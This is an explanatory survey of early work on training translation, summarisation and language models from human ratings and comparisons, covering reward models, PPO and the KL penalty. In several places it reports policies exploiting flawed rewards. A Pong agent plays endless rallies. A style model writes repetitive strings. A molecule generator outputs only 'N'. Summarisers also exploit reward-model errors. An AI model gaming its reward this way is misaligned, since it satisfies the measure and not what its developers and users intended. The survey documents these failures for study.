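*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) was the first study with real users, and it showed the problem of unreliable ratings in practice. It used about 148,000 star ratings that eBay customers had given to Spanish translations of 69,412 product titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations again. Their average ratings had practically no correlation with the customers' (−0.05), but the experts hardly agreed with each other either (0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When three other annotators checked 2,000 customer ratings, they accepted only 42.3%. Customers gave one title for a packet of bean seeds an average of 1.0, while the experts gave it 4.66. The customers had received no instructions, and it was unclear whether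 they were rating the translation, the photograph, the product or the delivery.

The researchers took a system that had never trained on product titles and trained it on the stored translations and ratings, without showing customers new translations. In one method, they used the ratings as rewards to make highly rated translations more likely relative to others. In another, they ignored the exact ratings and treated the stored translations as if they were references, combining maximum likelihood with minimum risk training.

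| Training on the stored translations | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Random ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Five-star translations as references | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size as references | 34.16 |
| All rated translations as references | 34.47 |

The customers' ratings were no more useful than random numbers. Using the five-star translations as references improved the system a great deal, but using a random selection improved it almost as much. The system improved because it was learning how eBay's existing translation system wrote product titles. The same group had improved product title translation with these reward methods when the scores came from BLEU, so the ratings are a more likely cause of the failure than the methods.

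Kreutzer and colleagues then tried feedback that customers gave without meaning to. When someone searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the customer clicked on a title, the researchers assumed it matched what the customer wanted. They rewarded each word in the translated title that also occurred in the original query. For example, a customer searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), but the system translated "lock" in a title as "cerradura". The reward favoured "candado", the customer's word.

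This gave 164,065 pairs of queries and titles. The researchers had to combine the reward with maximum likelihood training because, with the reward alone, the system would have learned to write only the words of the query.

| | BLEU | Query words found in the title |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on eBay's translations | 28.38 | 45.96% |
| Clicked titles as references, queries ignored | 34.39 | 63.21% |
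| With rewards for query words | 34.52 | 68.12% |

Most of the improvement again came from training on product titles. The queries added 0.13 BLEU points and about 5 percentage points of matching words, the measure used as the reward. This gain is modest but useful for a shop, because customers need to recognise the product they are looking for. The query-based reward also had an advantage over star ratings because it applied to single words, and so indicated which part of a title to change.

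Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, also obtained feedback on single tokens, but from deliberate judgements. Their system converted questions such as "How many hotels are there in Paris?" into queries for the map database OpenStreetMap. Users could hardly check the answer, since the database listed 951 hotels, and few could read the query. A program therefore turned each query into simple statements, such as that the town is Paris, which users marked as right or wrong in an average of 16.4 seconds per question. The program assigned each verdict to the corresponding tokens, so the system could learn from the correct parts of a faulty query. According to *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* (2018), users marked every statement as correct for 531 of 1,000 queries.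 Training on the human feedback significantly improved the system and worked better than training only on entirely correct queries. With a larger, simulated set of feedback, the F1 score rose by 7.45 points. This score combines the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it finds.

### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

After the eBay study, the Heidelberg researchers wanted to collect more reliable judgements. Many people expected comparisons to be easier and more consistent than ratings, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested this idea on German-to-English translations in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*.

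Researchers had two systems each translate 400 sentences from TED talks, which gave 800 translations. Sixteen students rated the translations one by one on a five-point scale. Fourteen others saw both translations of a sentence and picked the better one or stated no preference. All participants were fluent in both languages. Each group judged a quarter of the material twice, so the researchers could measure how consistent each person was and how well people agreed with each other.

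They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Type of judgement | Agreement between people | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Standardised ratings | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |

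Standardising ratings corrects for raters who are generally strict or generous, which has no equivalent for comparisons. It expresses each rating as the number of standard deviations above or below that rater's own average. If one rater averages 2 and another averages 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, a 3 from the first and a 5 from the second both become 1.

Agreement between people was fairly low, and about the same in both tasks. Standardised ratings were significantly better than raw ratings, but not significantly better than comparisons. People were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but with so few participants this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.16). They found comparisons slightly easier, giving them 5.69 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), against 4.8 for ratings. Their main difficulty with comparisons was choosing between two translations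 that were similar or equally bad. With ratings, it was weighing different kinds of errors against each other, especially in long sentences with one serious mistake.

Reliability also varied greatly from person to person. When the researchers kept only the eight most self-consistent raters, agreement among them rose to 0.51. Agreement among the five most self-consistent people who compared translations reached 0.39.

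The researchers then trained two reward models, one to predict the standardised ratings and another to fit the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. They tested how well each model ranked 1,314 other translations by comparing its scores with the proportion of words an editor would have to change to match the reference. A good reward model's scores should have a strongly negative correlation with this proportion, but both correlations were weak, at −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons.

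Even so, the reward models helped when the researchers used them to train a translation system. For each source sentence, the system sampled five translations and the reward model scored them. The researchers kept the samples close to the system's most probable translations, because the reward model might score unusual ones inaccurately.

| Training | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| Before learning from feedback | 27.0 |
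| Human ratings used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on human ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on human comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on automatic scores for the same translations | 28.2 |
| Automatic scores for every new sample | 32.5 |

The reward model gained 1.1 points from ratings of only 800 translations, about twice as much as training on the ratings directly. Direct training can use only the translations that people rated, while a reward model can score new ones. Human ratings led to nearly the same result as automatic scores for the same translations, so having few judgements seems to have been a bigger limitation than their inconsistency. This conclusion needs caution because all the reward models also trained on about 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, which made up about 80% of the examples during training. The researchers added these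 to prevent the models from memorising the small set of human judgements, but they make it harder to tell how much of the gain came from the human ratings.

The study is evidence against the belief that comparisons are necessarily more reliable than ratings. The researchers had even chosen sentence pairs that differed clearly in quality according to an automatic measure, which should have made comparing easier. But the evidence that ratings are better for training is weak. The 800 translations provided only 400 different pairs, so the model trained on comparisons had half as many examples, which may partly explain why it did worse. The final difference was 0.3 BLEU points, and no reader judged the resulting translations. The study also used only 30 students, one language pair and one kind of text, so it could not show whether the same would hold for longer texts or for raters who knew the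 languages less well.

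## How did summarisers learn from human judgements before large language models?

Unlike a translator, a summariser must decide what to leave out. Two good summaries of an article can therefore differ in content as well as wording, so a single reference summary is an even weaker standard than a single reference translation. From 2018, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt trained summarisers on readers' judgements instead.

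### How well does ROUGE agree with readers?

In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked people to summarise 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had used. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, of which 5.4 were marked by at least one of the five people who worked on the article, but only 0.6 by three or more. The latter figure rose to 1.4 when the summary had to answer three set questions, so some of the disagreement arose because nobody had told the writers what the summary was for.

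This variety affects the scores. *References Matter* (2025) scores human summaries against other human summaries of the same article, using 100 news articles with 11 summaries each. The average ROUGE-L score is only 28.5 out of 100. For a typical article, the human summaries' highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores are about 35 points apart, a wider range than among the outputs of different summarisation systems. If researchers use one reference per article, the ROUGE ranking of the systems depends heavily on which reference they pick.

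According to *SummEval* (2020), Chin-Yew Lin, who developed ROUGE, found it effective on the tasks of the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of public tests of summarisation systems, even with a single reference summary. But researchers usually compared systems by their average score over many articles, which cancels much of the error in individual scores. Reinforcement learning uses the score of each sampled summary, so these errors matter much more.

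Kryściński and colleagues found almost no correlation between ROUGE scores and human ratings of individual summaries. Five people rated each summary from 13 systems for relevance, consistency with the article, fluency and coherence, and the correlations with ROUGE were between 0.03 and 0.08. Adding more reference summaries didn't strengthen them. Kryściński and colleagues also checked 200 summaries by hand and found that 60 contained factual errors, which ROUGE isn't designed to detect. One article described a teacher who tackled a gunman, but in its summary the teacher opened fire.

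Averaging over many articles doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of systems with similar ROUGE scores, as is usual when researchers report an improvement. For these pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was close to zero.

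In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined automatic scores with human ratings to reduce the number of ratings needed while keeping the estimate of quality unbiased. This lowered the cost of evaluating summaries and answers to questions by only 7–13%, and they proved that no other unbiased method could save more with the same scores and ratings.

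### Adding one sentence at a time

The Darmstadt group built on Ryang and Abekawa (2012), whose *Framework of Automatic Text Summarization Using Reinforcement Learning* described summarisation as a Markov decision process (MDP). Ryang and Abekawa worked on extractive summarisation, in which a system copies sentences from the source instead of writing its own. They presented their paper as the first to use reinforcement learning for summarising text.

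In their process, the state is the set of sentences chosen so far, and each action adds a sentence or finishes the summary. Transitions are deterministic. If the draft exceeds the length limit, the only remaining action is to finish, with a reward of −1. Finishing within the limit gives a reward equal to the summary's score, and adding a sentence gives no reward.

No person judged these summaries during training. The score was a formula that rewarded relevance and penalised repetition:

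score = 0.9 × (sum of the sentences' relevance) − 0.1 × (sum of the similarities between pairs).

A sentence was more relevant if it resembled the source articles as a whole and came early in its own article. A summary's score was 0.9 times the total relevance of its sentences, minus 0.1 times the similarity between them. Suppose sentence A has a relevance of 0.8, B 0.65 and C 0.6, and A has a similarity of 0.9 to B and 0.1 to C. A and B together score 0.9 × 1.45 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.215, and A and C score 0.9 × 1.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.25. A and C score higher, although C is less relevant than B, because they repeat each other less.

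The program learned to estimate the value of a draft from 104 features, such as which of the 100 most important words it contained. It learned a separate policy for each topic, a group of ten news articles, over 300 practice attempts. On 50 topics from DUC 2004, its average ROUGE-1 score was 39.0, compared with 38.3 for the best system in the original competition.

A slower program that found the highest-scoring summary under the same formula reached only 34.7. Ryang and Abekawa's learner didn't find the highest-scoring summary, but its summaries had more in common with the references. They suggested that its features had steered it towards better summaries. A more thorough search would not have helped, because the formula was a poor measure of quality. They planned to try ROUGE or human evaluations as the reward.

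These trajectories are far shorter than those of a system that writes token by token. If sentences have about 25 words, a 100-word summary takes four additions and a final action. A DUC 2004 topic has 265 sentences on average, which gives about 200 million possible sets of four. A 100-token text takes 100 actions, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences. Adding sentence A and then C also leads to the same state as adding C and then A, whereas in token-level writing each order leads to a different state.

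Extraction also makes exploration easier, because even a random policy produces mostly grammatical sentences that a person can judge. But an extractive system can't shorten or combine sentences, and a copied sentence may make little sense without the ones around it.

### Ten comparisons instead of thousands

Which facts are important depends on the reader as well as the topic. Someone who knows little about the assassination of President Kennedy needs different facts from someone who has studied it for years. The Darmstadt researchers therefore wanted a system that could adapt to one person and one topic. Such a system is practical only if it needs very few judgements.

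Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) described their method in *APRIL*. It has the same name as a different method that Akrour and colleagues developed for robotics in 2012. Gao and colleagues were responding to the pairwise learning that Sokolov and colleagues had developed for translation, which uses each comparison for one small update of the policy and then discards it. That approach had needed hundreds of thousands of comparisons, even with a simulated user who never made mistakes. APRIL divides the work into two stages.

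In the first stage, the program assembles 10,000 random summaries of a topic and asks the user to compare a few pairs. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to the answers, which gives each summary a score based on the pairs of words it contains. Applying the logistic function to a summary's score gives a rough estimate of the probability that it is the best. For the next comparison, the program picks the two summaries whose estimates are closest to one half. It then mixes the learned scores with a hand-made formula of the kind Ryang and Abekawa used. The learned scores have a weight of 0.3 after 10 comparisons and 0.7 after 100.

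The second stage needs no user. The program practises building summaries 5,000 times, and the reward for each is its position in the learned ranking. A summary that ranks above 9,000 of the 10,000 gets a reward of 0.9.

The split saves human effort because the ranking also applies to summaries the user has never seen. Ten comparisons allow ten updates of the policy with the older method, whereas APRIL can use them to score thousands of practice summaries. The older method also prioritises pairs with a large expected difference in quality, which quickly separates good summaries from bad ones but is slow to find the best among the good. The choice of pairs affected how well the ranking was learned. After 100 comparisons by a perfectly consistent simulated user, the correlation between the learned ranking and the user's own was 0.38 with random pairs, 0.49 with the older method's pairs and 0.59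 with APRIL's, compared with 0.30 for the hand-made formula alone.

Gao and colleagues tested the complete system on 139 topics from DUC 2001, 2002 and 2004. Simulated users compared two summaries at a time and were meant to choose the one with the higher combined ROUGE score, but some made mistakes, especially when the scores were close. The noisiest user picked the better summary only 73% of the time when the scores differed by about a third of the scale. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for DUC 2004.

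| Simulated user | Comparisons per topic | Older method | APRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Perfect | 10 | 37.8 | 41.0 |
| Perfect | 100 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| Noisiest | 10 | 37.3 | 38.8 |
| Noisiest | 100 | 38.1 | 39.1 |

With a perfect user, APRIL got better results from ten comparisons than the older method did from 100. But on DUC 2002 the difference was small, with APRIL scoring 39.3 and the older method 39.1. APRIL also depended on its hand-made formula, because a ranking learned from ten comparisons alone was no better than the formula alone. Since ROUGE determined both the users' preferences and the final score, the table measures how efficiently the system learned, not whether readers would like the summaries.

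Seven people then read summaries that both methods had produced for three topics after ten comparisons by the perfect simulated user. All seven preferred APRIL's summary on every topic. These readers judged the finished summaries but did not train the system.

### Real users in the loop

The follow-up, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019), began with a study of how people compare summaries. Twelve participants took 43 seconds on average to choose between two summaries, and 102 seconds to mark the important word pairs in a single summary, the feedback an earlier system required. They rated comparisons easier to use, at 3.8 against 2.4 on a five-point scale. At 43 seconds each, ten comparisons take about seven minutes, while 100,000 would take one person about 1,200 hours.

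The participants' choices agreed with ROUGE more often when the gap in ROUGE scores was wide. Gao and colleagues put the combined ROUGE score on a scale from 0 to 10 and fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the choices, dividing the difference between two scores by 2.14. For two summaries that scored 5.02 and 3.99, the formula predicts that 62% of people will choose the first, and 7 of the 12 participants did. For scores of 6.52 and 1.46, it predicts 91%, and all 12 chose the first summary; the second included radio and television listings. The researchers called agreement with ROUGE "reliability", but a reader who disagreed with ROUGE over two similar summaries may well have been right. The result helps explain why ROUGE could be useful for sorting random extracts but still fail to separate the outputs of good systems.

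They used this formula to simulate more realistic users and changed how the program chose its pairs. Each new comparison included one summary from the previous pair, so ten comparisons required reading 11 summaries instead of 20. The other summary was as different as possible from the first, which made the choice easier and covered a wider range of possible summaries. The program also now used a neural network to estimate the value of each draft. On DUC 2004, ten comparisons by the simulated user raised ROUGE-1 from 37.3 to 38.8, and 100 raised it to 40.7.

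Finally, seven real people each made ten comparisons on three topics and then chose between the resulting summary and one produced without feedback. On the first topic, six preferred the summary based on their feedback, and on the second, five did. Four did on the third topic, even though the summaries based on feedback had lower ROUGE scores on average there.

Readers also judged summaries that APRIL and the older method produced after ten comparisons by real users. They were evenly divided on one topic and preferred APRIL's summaries in 82% and 75% of cases on the other two. These results are encouraging, but they come from very few people and topics. Most of the summaries were also based on someone else's feedback, so the test measured general quality rather than how well the system had adapted to the reader. APRIL also had to learn from scratch for each new topic.

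### A reward learned from 2,500 summaries

Another team from the same laboratory wanted a reward that would work for any news article without asking the user more questions. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used ratings that Chaganty and colleagues had collected for summaries of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each article had a human reference summary and one summary from each of four systems, including two by Paulus and colleagues. Five crowdworkers had rated each summary's overall quality as −1, 0 or 1, and Böhm and colleagues averaged the five ratings.

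They trained the reward model in two ways. First, they trained it to predict the average rating. Second, they converted the ratings into comparisons, as Sugiyama and colleagues had done for dialogues, and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to them. Pairs with equal ratings did not contribute to this second kind of training.

The model took the article and the summary as input, with no reference summary. The best version converted them into numbers using BERT, a network Google had already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. The researchers trained only a small network on top of BERT and left BERT itself unchanged, partly because 2,500 summaries were too few to retrain it.

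They tested the model on summaries it had not trained on. A summary counted as "good" if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the best two for its article. The last column of the table shows what share of the summaries identified as good by each measure were good according to the raters.

| Measure | Needs a reference | Rank correlation with ratings | Correct "good" picks |
|---|---|---|---|
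| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.29 | 39% |
| ROUGE-2 | Yes | 0.26 | 41% |
| BLEU-4 | Yes | 0.31 | 41% |
| Reward model, text encoder trained on the ratings | No | 0.32 | 48% |
| Reward model with BERT | No | 0.51 | 56% |

The correlations for ROUGE are low, though higher than those Kryściński and colleagues found with different systems and ratings. More than half of the summaries that ROUGE classed as good were not. Much of the reward model's advantage came from BERT, since an encoder that learned from the ratings without BERT's pretraining did little better than BLEU. The choice between ratings and comparisons mattered less. With BERT, predicting the ratings directly gave a correlation of 0.49.

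### Did readers prefer the new summaries?

Böhm and colleagues used the reward model to train two summarisers. The first was extractive and learned a new policy for each article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles, along with those of two systems trained on ROUGE, on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Extractive system | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | Learned from ratings | 39.6 | 2.52 |
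| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 |
| ExtAbsRL, without rewriting | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 |

The three systems rank in the opposite order by human rating and by ROUGE. The system that people rated lowest wrote the longest summaries, which tends to raise ROUGE scores at this length, and repeated itself in four of the 30. The systems also differed in their learning methods, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

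The second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the reward. ExtAbsRL selects sentences, then has another network rewrite them. The researchers trained the selector once with ROUGE and once with the learned reward, which was calculated as the change in the draft's score after each added sentence. Three people then rated the summaries of 20 articles. The average rating was 1.75 with ROUGE and 2.20 with the learned reward (p = 0.0057). The raters preferred the learned-reward summaries for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE summaries for 15%. Training with the learned reward gave a lower ROUGE-1 score, 39.2 compared with 40.9.

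Böhm and colleagues compared their 2,500 rated summaries with the 287,000 reference summaries that the best systems trained on. This comparison understates how much data their method needed, because each rated summary required five judgements, BERT had learned from a great deal of other text, and the network that rewrote the sentences was itself trained on references. Still, a fairly small set of human ratings produced a better reward than ROUGE, and readers noticed the difference in both experiments.

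### What the early summarisers lacked

The Darmstadt systems had no generator pretrained on large amounts of text, like the one Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used for summarisation in 2020. They used BERT only to help the reward model assess text. The extractive systems could only copy, and ExtAbsRL's rewriting network was trained only on news summaries. The reward played no part in training that network, so it couldn't correct the network's mistakes. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent Floyd Mayweather had turned up late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

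Researchers did not update the reward models with new human judgements as the summarisers improved. In Böhm and colleagues' experiment, the ratings were of summaries by older systems and human writers. A policy trained on the resulting reward could produce kinds of summaries that no rater had seen, and the reward model's scores for these might be wrong. People did rate the final summaries, but the researchers didn't use those ratings for further training. APRIL collected comparisons directly from the user, but only of randomly assembled summaries and only before the policy started to learn.

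Neither of Böhm and colleagues' systems had a KL penalty or any other general limit on exploiting errors in the reward. Such errors were common. Of the summaries that the best reward model picked as good, 44% were not good according to the raters. Copying whole sentences limited the damage, because a policy that can't choose individual words can't produce the kind of broken text that Paulus and colleagues had obtained from a ROUGE reward. Böhm and colleagues also added rules by hand. Their extractive system received a bonus of 0.5 for each of an article's first three sentences that it used, and the other had to stop adding sentences once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference. The first rule works for news, where the main facts usually come first, but not for texts in general. The second requires a reference summary, which a new article wouldn't have.

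## How was a pretrained language model first trained on human comparisons?

In 2019 a team at OpenAI used people's choices between texts to train GPT-2, a language model already pretrained on a large collection of web pages. The early summarisers had been trained without a pretrained language model, new human judgements during training, or a general way to limit exploitation of the reward. The team took its solutions to the last two problems from research on simulated robots, video games and melodies.

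### Comparing clips of robots and games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or put into a formula. Reinforcement learning with large neural networks can take thousands of hours of practice, far too much for a person to reward by hand. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, therefore had people judge a small part of the practice and used a reward model for the rest. Three processes ran at the same time:

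1. The policy acted in a simulated world and learned from the reward model's predictions.
2. A program cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour. A person picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. The reward model kept training on the comparisons as they came in.

The reward model gave a number to each step of a clip, and clips from the Atari games had 25 steps. To predict which of two clips a person would choose, the program added up the numbers for each clip and put the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula. A single comparison doesn't show which step made a clip better, but similar steps occur in many clips, so the model can gradually learn which steps do. Rafailov and colleagues later used the Bradley-Terry formula in the same way for texts, with tokens in place of steps.

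Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes a predicted probability p to 0.9 × p + 0.05. This limits the effect of an accidental choice. If the sums differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip, the plain formula gives a loss of about 10, while the corrected one gives about 3.

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as running or balancing a pole, 700 human comparisons led to nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, however, the policy trained on comparisons did better than the same kind of learner trained on the game's score. A learner that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, but people also rewarded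 it for getting close to overtaking one.

The comparisons took between 30 minutes and five hours per task and covered less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. They also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

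The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal, because the policy later reached situations that no clip had covered. In the table tennis game Pong, such a policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

The researchers preferred comparisons to ratings because they found that people gave comparisons more consistently. Even when a program supplied perfectly consistent feedback, comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. Kreutzer and colleagues later found that people were not clearly more consistent when comparing translations than when rating them.

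A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), noted that a policy exploring at random can produce clips so alike that comparing them teaches it little. The paper added demonstrations by human players to give the policy a better start. A pretrained language model already has a better start because its first attempts are readable text. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano recalls building a prototype with recurrent language models in mid-2017, which "didn't look promising enough to scale up". A larger team under Geoffrey Irving took up the idea at OpenAI in 2018.

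### Choosing the best of four texts

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a version of GPT-2 on human comparisons. The model had 774 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In two of the four tasks, it continued a passage from a book, either in a positive mood or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or posts from Reddit.

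The training had these steps:

1. The language model wrote four texts for each prompt, and a person picked the best.
2. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the language model to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for departing from the starting model.
4. In some experiments, people also judged texts from the changing language model, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way.

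With four options, a person has to read a long prompt only once for a choice that ranks one text above three others. The loss for a single choice is

L = −log(e^r(chosen) / Σ e^r(i)),

where r is the reward model's score and the sum is over all four texts. Suppose the scores are 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 0.61, which add up to 5.97, so the model predicts that people will pick the first text with a probability of 2.72/5.97, or 0.46. If they do, the loss is 0.79. If they pick the last text, which has a predicted probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.29. With only two texts, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

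Ziegler and colleagues had first asked labellers to rate texts from 1 to 10. But good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the model's texts changed. Scores also tended to cluster around a few values, such as 7 and 8, so a careless labeller could pass the quality checks by always giving one of them.

The reward model was a second copy of the language model with a new final layer. GPT-2 converts a text into a list of numbers, from which it normally computes the probability of every possible next token. The new layer instead combined these numbers into a single score. This layer started with random weights, while the rest of the network started with the language model's trained weights. Böhm and colleagues had built their reward model on BERT in a similar way that year.

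The researchers tried to use one network as both the policy, which wrote text, and the reward model, which scored it, but they couldn't make it work. The policy trained on two million texts, while the reward model trained on at most 60,000 human choices. To stay good at scoring, a shared network would have had to train on the same choices many times, and it would have begun to memorise them.

What people compared had also changed since 2017. Christiano and colleagues had used clips from the middle of long runs, usually starting in different situations, and their reward model scored every step. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used whole texts that began with the same prompt, and their reward model gave each text one score. In the token-level view, this score arrives at the end of the trajectory. The 2017 reward model had therefore done part of the credit assignment by estimating which steps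 were good, while the 2019 model left all of it to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Proximal policy optimisation

That algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had developed at OpenAI and described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. A basic policy gradient method uses each sampled text for one update and then discards it. Reusing the text would save effort, but after the first update it no longer comes from the current policy, and repeated updates on old samples often change the policy so much that they ruin it. Christiano and colleagues had trained their robots with an earlier method that limits the size of each update through a fairly complicated calculation. PPO achieves a similar effect with a simple formula.

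For each token, the program divides its current probability by the probability it had when the policy sampled it. If q is this ratio and A is the token's advantage, meaning how much better than expected the result was, training maximises the average of

min(q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. The usual choice, ε = 0.2, gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

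Suppose a token had a probability of 0.5 when the policy sampled it, and its advantage A is 0.2. As its probability rises to 0.6, the ratio q rises to 1.2 and the objective to 0.24. At a probability of 0.7, q × A is 0.28, but the clipped value is still 0.24, and the formula takes the smaller of the two. Raising the probability beyond 0.6 therefore does not increase the objective until the program collects new samples.

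If the advantage is −0.2, lowering the probability below 0.4 likewise gains nothing. But if updates for other texts have raised the token's probability to 0.7, q × A is −0.28 and the clipped value is −0.24. The minimum is the unclipped −0.28, so the gradient still lowers the probability. Schulman and colleagues took the minimum because it ignores a large change only when that change would improve the objective.

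The limits are relative to a token's old probability, so a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. The clip removes the incentive to move a token's probability past the limit, but updates for other tokens can still move it further.

Schulman and colleagues tested the formula on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. With ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With no limit on the updates, it was −0.39, because on one task the policy became far worse than a random one. PPO has since become one of the most popular algorithms of its kind, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). Researchers are still looking for replacements for the clip, as in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*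 (2026).

Ziegler and colleagues sampled texts in batches of 1,024 for the style tasks and 512 for summaries, and went over each batch four times.

### The KL penalty

PPO keeps each update small, but two million texts make about 2,000 batches of 1,024, and many small steps can still take a model a long way from where it began. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also compared the model with its starting point. The reward for a text y written after a prompt x was

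R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the model being trained, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a text scores 2.0, the log-probability ratio is 5 and β is 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which leaves a reward of 1.5. A log ratio of 5 means that the trained model is about 148 times as likely to write this text as the starting model was. In a continuation of 24 tokens, an average increase of about 23% in each token's probability is enough to produce that ratio.

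The log ratio can be negative for a single text, but its average over the trained model's output distribution is never negative. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's writing varied. It also keeps the texts similar to those the reward model learned from, where its scores are most reliable. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, since labellers judged only the mood or the description and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. Without it, a model trained to sound positive wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

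The penalty also determines what the training is aiming for. The policy with the highest average reward gives each text a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the starting model is three times as likely to write text A as text B, but B's reward is 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the higher reward multiplies B's odds relative to A by e², or about 7.4, so the best policy writes B about 2.5 times as often as A. With β = 1, the factor is only 1.2, and A remains more likely. In a test with a smaller model and a known reward, the trained policies fell clearly short of the optimum after two million texts, though longer training closed most of the gap.

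The researchers fixed β at 0.1 for summarizing news and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they set a target for the KL divergence, 10 for positive mood and 6 for description, and adjusted β after each batch. If the divergence was 10% above the target, β rose by 1%, and no single adjustment could exceed 2%.

### From melodies to conversations

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had adapted it from KL-control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a given policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to music. They trained a recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. Training maximised the average of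 the reward r divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the original network. Multiplying this by c gives Ziegler and colleagues' objective, with c in place of β.

In the original network's output, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated passage. After training with any of three variants of the method, almost none did. In 192 pairwise judgements, listeners rated the melodies of all three variants significantly higher than the original network's. A network trained on the rules alone, with no penalty, lost what it had learned from real songs. The original network gave that network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, as expected if they had been picked at random from the 38 possible actions.

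In the same paper, the researchers tried the method on chemical formulas for possible drugs. They noticed that a model could exploit the reward by writing only "N" or an endless chain of carbon atoms, so they added further penalties by hand.

Each note was an action and the state was all the notes so far, as in the token-level view of text. Jaques and colleagues called the process "non-Markovian", but a state that contains the whole melody so far has the Markov property.

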